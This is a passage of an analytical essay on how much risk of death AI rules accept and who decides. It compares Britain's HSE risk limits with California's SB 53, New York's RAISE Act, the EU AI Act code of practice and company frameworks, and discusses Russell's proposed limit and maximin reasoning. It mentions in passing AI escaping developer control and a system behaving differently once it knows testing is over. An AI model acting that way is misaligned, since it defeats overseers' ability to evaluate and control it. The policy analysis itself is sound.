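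This is a good answer to the claim that imposing a risk without consent is always wrong, but it doesn't show that every risk is acceptable. Endörfer reports Rahul Kumar's view that a principle could allow commercial flights if airlines had to take proper care and anyone they injured had a claim to compensation. Yunmeng Cai would require a guarantee that victims will receive enough to reduce their harm. A company that sells a medical chatbot could meet such conditions by testing it, buying insurance and paying the patients it injures. No insurer could compensate anyone for extinction, so the comparison with aviation fails for the greatest danger. A patient who dies because a safety law delayed her medicine can't be compensated either, so these conditions don't automatically favour the law over the developers.

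The developers could at least pay for the workers' losses. If the restrictions are necessary because the developers were endangering everyone, it seems fairer to take the $200 billion from them and their investors than to charge every taxpayer $606. The electricians and builders took ordinary jobs and had little say in what the developers did with the finished data centres. Taxpayers would have to cover whatever the developers couldn't, but the safety would be worth up to $1,000 to each of them.

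## How much risk to life do AI rules accept, and who decides?

If a company may impose some risk on people who never agreed to it, someone has to decide how much. Regulators did this long ago for chemical works and nuclear power stations, and Britain's regulator published its limits as numbers. The rules for frontier AI contain figures for deaths and dollars, but no limit on how likely the deaths may be.

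### A limit, with a price below it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, explains in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that regulators draw on three kinds of standard. One limits the risk that anyone may be made to bear, whatever the benefits. Another compares costs and benefits in money. The third requires the best available technology. HSE thinks each has problems when used alone. A limit on risk leads officials to rely on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, while cost-benefit analysis puts no upper bound on risk. The technological standard would require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory.

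HSE therefore combined them. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable however useful the activity is. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors usually don't ask for further reductions. A company may continue an activity with a risk between those levels only if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

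If a factory exposes one family next door to a 1 in 5,000 risk of death each year, its owners can't defend this by pointing to a thousand jobs or to the low average risk in the town. Above the limit, safety has close to lexical priority over money. Below it, HSE puts a price on preventing a death but weights the comparison towards safety. Under a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs twice what its benefits are worth, but the British test may still require it.

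HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. In 2003 prices, removing that risk is worth:

Deaths: 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

Injuries, calculated in the same way = £2,599

Total = £9,283

HSE doubts that the required spending would exceed ten times the benefit here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. There is no fixed formula for this multiple, but HSE says inspectors use rules of thumb of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

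HSE sets a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. That was a political decision about one place, and nobody derived the figure from the value of a life.

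Required spending jumps oddly at the limit. An accident that would kill 50 people, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2003 price, preventing those deaths is worth £13,368 a year, or about £134,000 with a factor of ten. A company just below the limit could therefore refuse a measure that cost £200,000 a year, while a company just above it would have to cut the risk almost regardless of cost or close the plant. No estimate of such a rare accident is precise enough to justify so sharp a difference. HSE partly concedes this by calling its limits guidelines, and adds that they rarely decide a case because most industries keep risks well below them.

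In its own analysis, a company may count only the costs it bears. If a regulator applied this rule to AI, a developer could count its lost revenue, but nobody would count the harm to patients whose medicine came late. When HSE writes regulations, it considers the new dangers they might create, but it leaves larger choices, such as whether the money would do more good in hospitals, to the government. A legislature would therefore have to consider the woman of seventy with cancer when it set the limit, because the inspector who applied it could not.

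### What the AI laws say

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), also uses the number 50. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escape from the control of the developer or user.

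HSE attaches a frequency to its 50 deaths, but California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material." A court could read that phrase as 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, though it presumably excludes wild speculation. The law makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, as CalMatters notes, send the state summaries of some of their assessments, but it doesn't forbid developers to run such a risk. A bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 also gave no number, but it would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

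New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows California's law closely. The amended text from the New York State Legislature has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a developer's own framework defines the thresholds for judging whether a model could present a catastrophic risk. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the developer may not make materially false statements about that risk. So the developer chooses how much risk to accept, and the state can punish it for lying about the result.

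Dividing California's $1 billion threshold by its 50-person threshold does not show that the state values a life at $20 million. New York's thresholds were 100 people or $1 billion when the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment lowered the number of people to 50 and left the dollar amount unchanged. The same division would imply that New York doubled the value of a life from $10 million to $20 million within months, though nobody had argued for that change. It would also treat a serious injury as equal to a death.

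Putting a price on life would let us add deaths and property damage into a single loss, which these laws don't do. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. At $20 million a life, the total loss would be $1.88 billion, nearly twice the threshold for property damage. The thresholds mark two separate points at which legislators thought an incident was bad enough to need special rules.

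### Europe and the companies

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not set an acceptable probability of causing a given number of deaths.

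A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to specify in advance which systemic risks they will accept, and to use those criteria in deciding whether to proceed with a model. They have to describe levels of risk mainly by what a model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from relaxing the standard just before a launch. This protects against commercial pressure, but it doesn't prevent companies from choosing a lax standard at the start.

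The code also includes a version of HSE's technological standard. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for companies to use at least state-of-the-art measures in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This rule doesn't require an agreed probability. But if the best methods in the industry are poor, a company can meet the standard while its model remains very dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand information and even to have a model recalled, so a company's judgement in Europe is not necessarily final.

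The companies' own frameworks mostly set thresholds by capability. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also specifies severity, covering harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under that framework, a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

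| | Severity | Capability or kind of incident | Acceptable probability | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, for industry | One death, or 50 in one accident | None | 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public; 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths | Regulator |
| California and New York | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage | Weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, loss of control | None | Developer |
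| EU act and code | Serious harm to health, safety, rights or society | Levels that each developer defines | None | Developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm | Specific dangerous abilities | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "High" and "Critical" abilities | None | OpenAI |

Capability thresholds are practical because evaluators can test whether a model succeeds at a set of tasks, but the result doesn't measure risk. Two models that are equally good at designing a virus might pose different risks because one company checks its customers carefully and the other lets anyone download the model. The danger also depends on how many people want to make a virus and can get the materials. A framework that requires a company to stop once its model can do a given task therefore rests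 on an unstated judgement about probability, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that judgement was cautious or reckless.

### One in 100 million

In December 2025, commenting on a safety ranking of AI companies, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, asked the companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million. He took the figure from requirements for nuclear reactors and contrasted it with company leaders' estimates of the danger, which reach one in ten or higher. The comparison is reasonable, because a reactor accident can ruin a region, and a technology that might end humanity should meet at least as strict a standard.

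To see how strict this is, suppose that losing control would kill all 8 billion people, and compare Russell's figure with HSE's limits. The last row extends HSE's criterion for large accidents by assuming, as in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn), that the tolerable frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion

| Limit | Chance of extinction each year | Expected deaths each year |
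|---|---|---|
| HSE's maximum for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| HSE's limit for large accidents, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

HSE warns that its limit for large accidents applies directly only to industrial sites, and nobody would seriously enforce a limit of 1 in 800 billion. But the table shows that a limit on each person's risk, which works well for a family living next to a factory, is too weak for a danger everyone shares. That limit was meant to stop a few people from bearing an unfair burden, and it doesn't account for how many others would die at the same time.

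Even that weak limit would matter if the pessimists are right. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade comes to at least 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times HSE's maximum for the public. At that level, no benefit could normally justify continuing development. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, which is within the tolerable region. Developers could then continue, but they would have to take every precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would prevent 1,650 expected deaths a year in the United States alone, a benefit worth $23 billion at the health department's $14.1 million per life. With the threshold for gross disproportion set at ten times the benefit, the industry might have to spend $230 billion a year. So even on the optimists' figure,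 it would have to spend far more on safety than it does now, if anyone could identify a measure that effective.

Nobody can yet check whether a company has met a numerical limit, which is the main objection to setting one. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 100 million years would take about 300 million years of operation without one. Nuclear engineers avoid this by estimating how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and calculating the chance that enough of them fail together. AI has no equivalent list of parts with known failure rates, and a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently once it can tell the test is over.

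A legal limit of 1 in 100 million for AI could encourage companies to produce estimates that meet it without good evidence. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions.

Russell would require developers to prove that their systems are safe enough. If a company can't, that is a reason to keep its system off the market, as it would be for a new drug. This is a fair answer to companies that treat not knowing the risk as permission to proceed. But when no method of proof exists, the limit works as a ban of unknown length, and its supporters ought to justify it as a ban, including any deaths it might cause by delaying medicines.

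In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. Companies would state an acceptable level of risk, use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Risk estimates would be too uncertain to decide a launch on their own, but critics could see what level of risk the company was aiming for and dispute how it derived the thresholds. Regulators could also start by setting numerical limits where harm can already be measured. For example, a regulator can count the patients harmed per million consultations with a medical chatbot and withdraw the product if the rate is too high.

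### Planning for the worst case

When probabilities are this uncertain, officials could decide without them by using maximin, the rule that we should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can require companies to guard their most capable models against theft, at a cost of $1 billion. If it does, the worst outcome is that the precaution was unnecessary and the $1 billion was wasted. If it doesn't, the worst outcome is that terrorists steal a model and kill millions of people. Under maximin, the government should require the precaution, however unlikely the theft is.

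Maximin is absurd as a general rule for making decisions. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that anyone who followed it could never cross a street, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. It also treats a 1 in 10 chance of disaster the same as a 1 in a quadrillion chance, so anyone who followed it would give in to Pascal's mugger, who demands money by threatening an extremely unlikely catastrophe.

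Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends a limited version of the maximin rule in his article *Maximin* (2020). He thinks the rule can be reasonable when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', and when avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. John Rawls set similar conditions for using maximin in his theory of justice. Guarding AI models against theft seems to meet Sunstein's conditions, but crossing a street doesn't, because we know roughly how dangerous it is.

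A pause of many years is a harder case, because delaying cures may mean giving up too much. Delay also has catastrophic worst cases, such as a pandemic that better AI could have stopped or a dangerous system built by a less careful government. If the worst outcome is extinction with or without a pause, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Sunstein similarly argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both action and inaction, since precautions create risks too.

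Someone who favours a pause can reply that the two disasters aren't equally credible. Many researchers can describe how an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, whereas a delay would lead to extinction only if several further things went wrong. That may well be true, but it relies on probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. HSE's approach to precaution is milder and more useful here. It calls for stricter measures and gives more weight to the consequences as a danger becomes more uncertain and less reversible, but it still takes likelihood into account. A government could also look for measures that improve the worst case on both sides. Lifland's negotiated slowdown with China is meant to do this, since an agreement that both countries could verify would reduce both the danger of racing and the danger of being overtaken.

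### Who may set the limit

Britain is now arguing about whether its regulators should have set these numbers at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) complains that the duty to reduce risk has become a ratchet. Its clearest example begins with HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. On the usual assumption that each sievert of radiation adds a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, this translates into a dose of:

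1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans, and one transatlantic flight adds 0.08. The target was meant to be the point where inspectors could stop asking questions, but companies came to treat it as a requirement. One reactor design gained expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If a legislature adopted Russell's number for AI, companies might likewise spend heavily to improve the calculated figure, with little effect on the danger.

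The taskforce blames the government for never saying how much risk was tolerable and leaving regulators to decide. It argues that ministers should make this decision, because it depends on what society values, and that regulators should apply it. It would also replace the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportionality. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that a judge had already called the stricter test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In March 2026 the government backed the taskforce's recommendations. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, it also asked an expert panel to report by June on how the nuclear industry applies HSE's scheme.

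39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) considers how far the reforms might reduce regulators' independence. A minister who has promised new power stations has a motive to find their risks tolerable. A president who sees AI as a contest with China would have a similar motive to tolerate the risks of AI. This danger is smaller if ministers have to set a general limit on risk before they know which company it will affect, and an independent regulator then decides whether the company has met it.

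Developers of frontier AI do most of the work of both estimating its risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable. They know their systems best, which is a good reason to have them estimate the risk, but not to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, particularly when they profit from a higher limit. They can also change the limit. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Either change may be sensible for a company facing competition, but a limit that depends on what competitors do gives the public little protection from the risks that competition creates.

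The Open University's teaching material describes the alternative, in which scientists measure risks and society as a whole decides what is tolerable, with no group privileged by right. But society includes people who think a life is beyond price, economists who value each life saved at $14 million, and others who care most about future generations. More evidence about AI won't make them agree. Requiring unanimous consent would let one person block any decision, so they need a procedure that the losing side can respect.

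Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed this problem in the 1990s, asking how a health system could fairly refuse to pay for some treatments when people disagreed about the principles. They proposed four conditions. The decision and its reasons must be public, the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, people must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised, and someone must enforce the other three conditions. The American AI laws partly meet the first condition by making companies publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but they do much less to meet the others. For example, a Sacramento resident who reads a company's framework and thinks the company accepts too much risk has no right to a hearing.

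Even a fair vote can have an unfair result if the majority gets the benefits and a minority bears the danger. HSE's limit on individual risk guards against this because no majority, however large, can raise anyone's risk above it. People who disagree about the value of life might also accept such a scheme more readily than a pure calculation, since it rules out some risks altogether and weighs the rest.

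The Kenyan farmer would still have no vote, and a world referendum is unlikely. An international agreement could give his government a say, though many governments represent their citizens poorly. Until such an agreement exists, a legislature in California or Brussels could at least limit his risk of death to the level it sets for its own voters, and require a developer to show that it had counted the risk to him.
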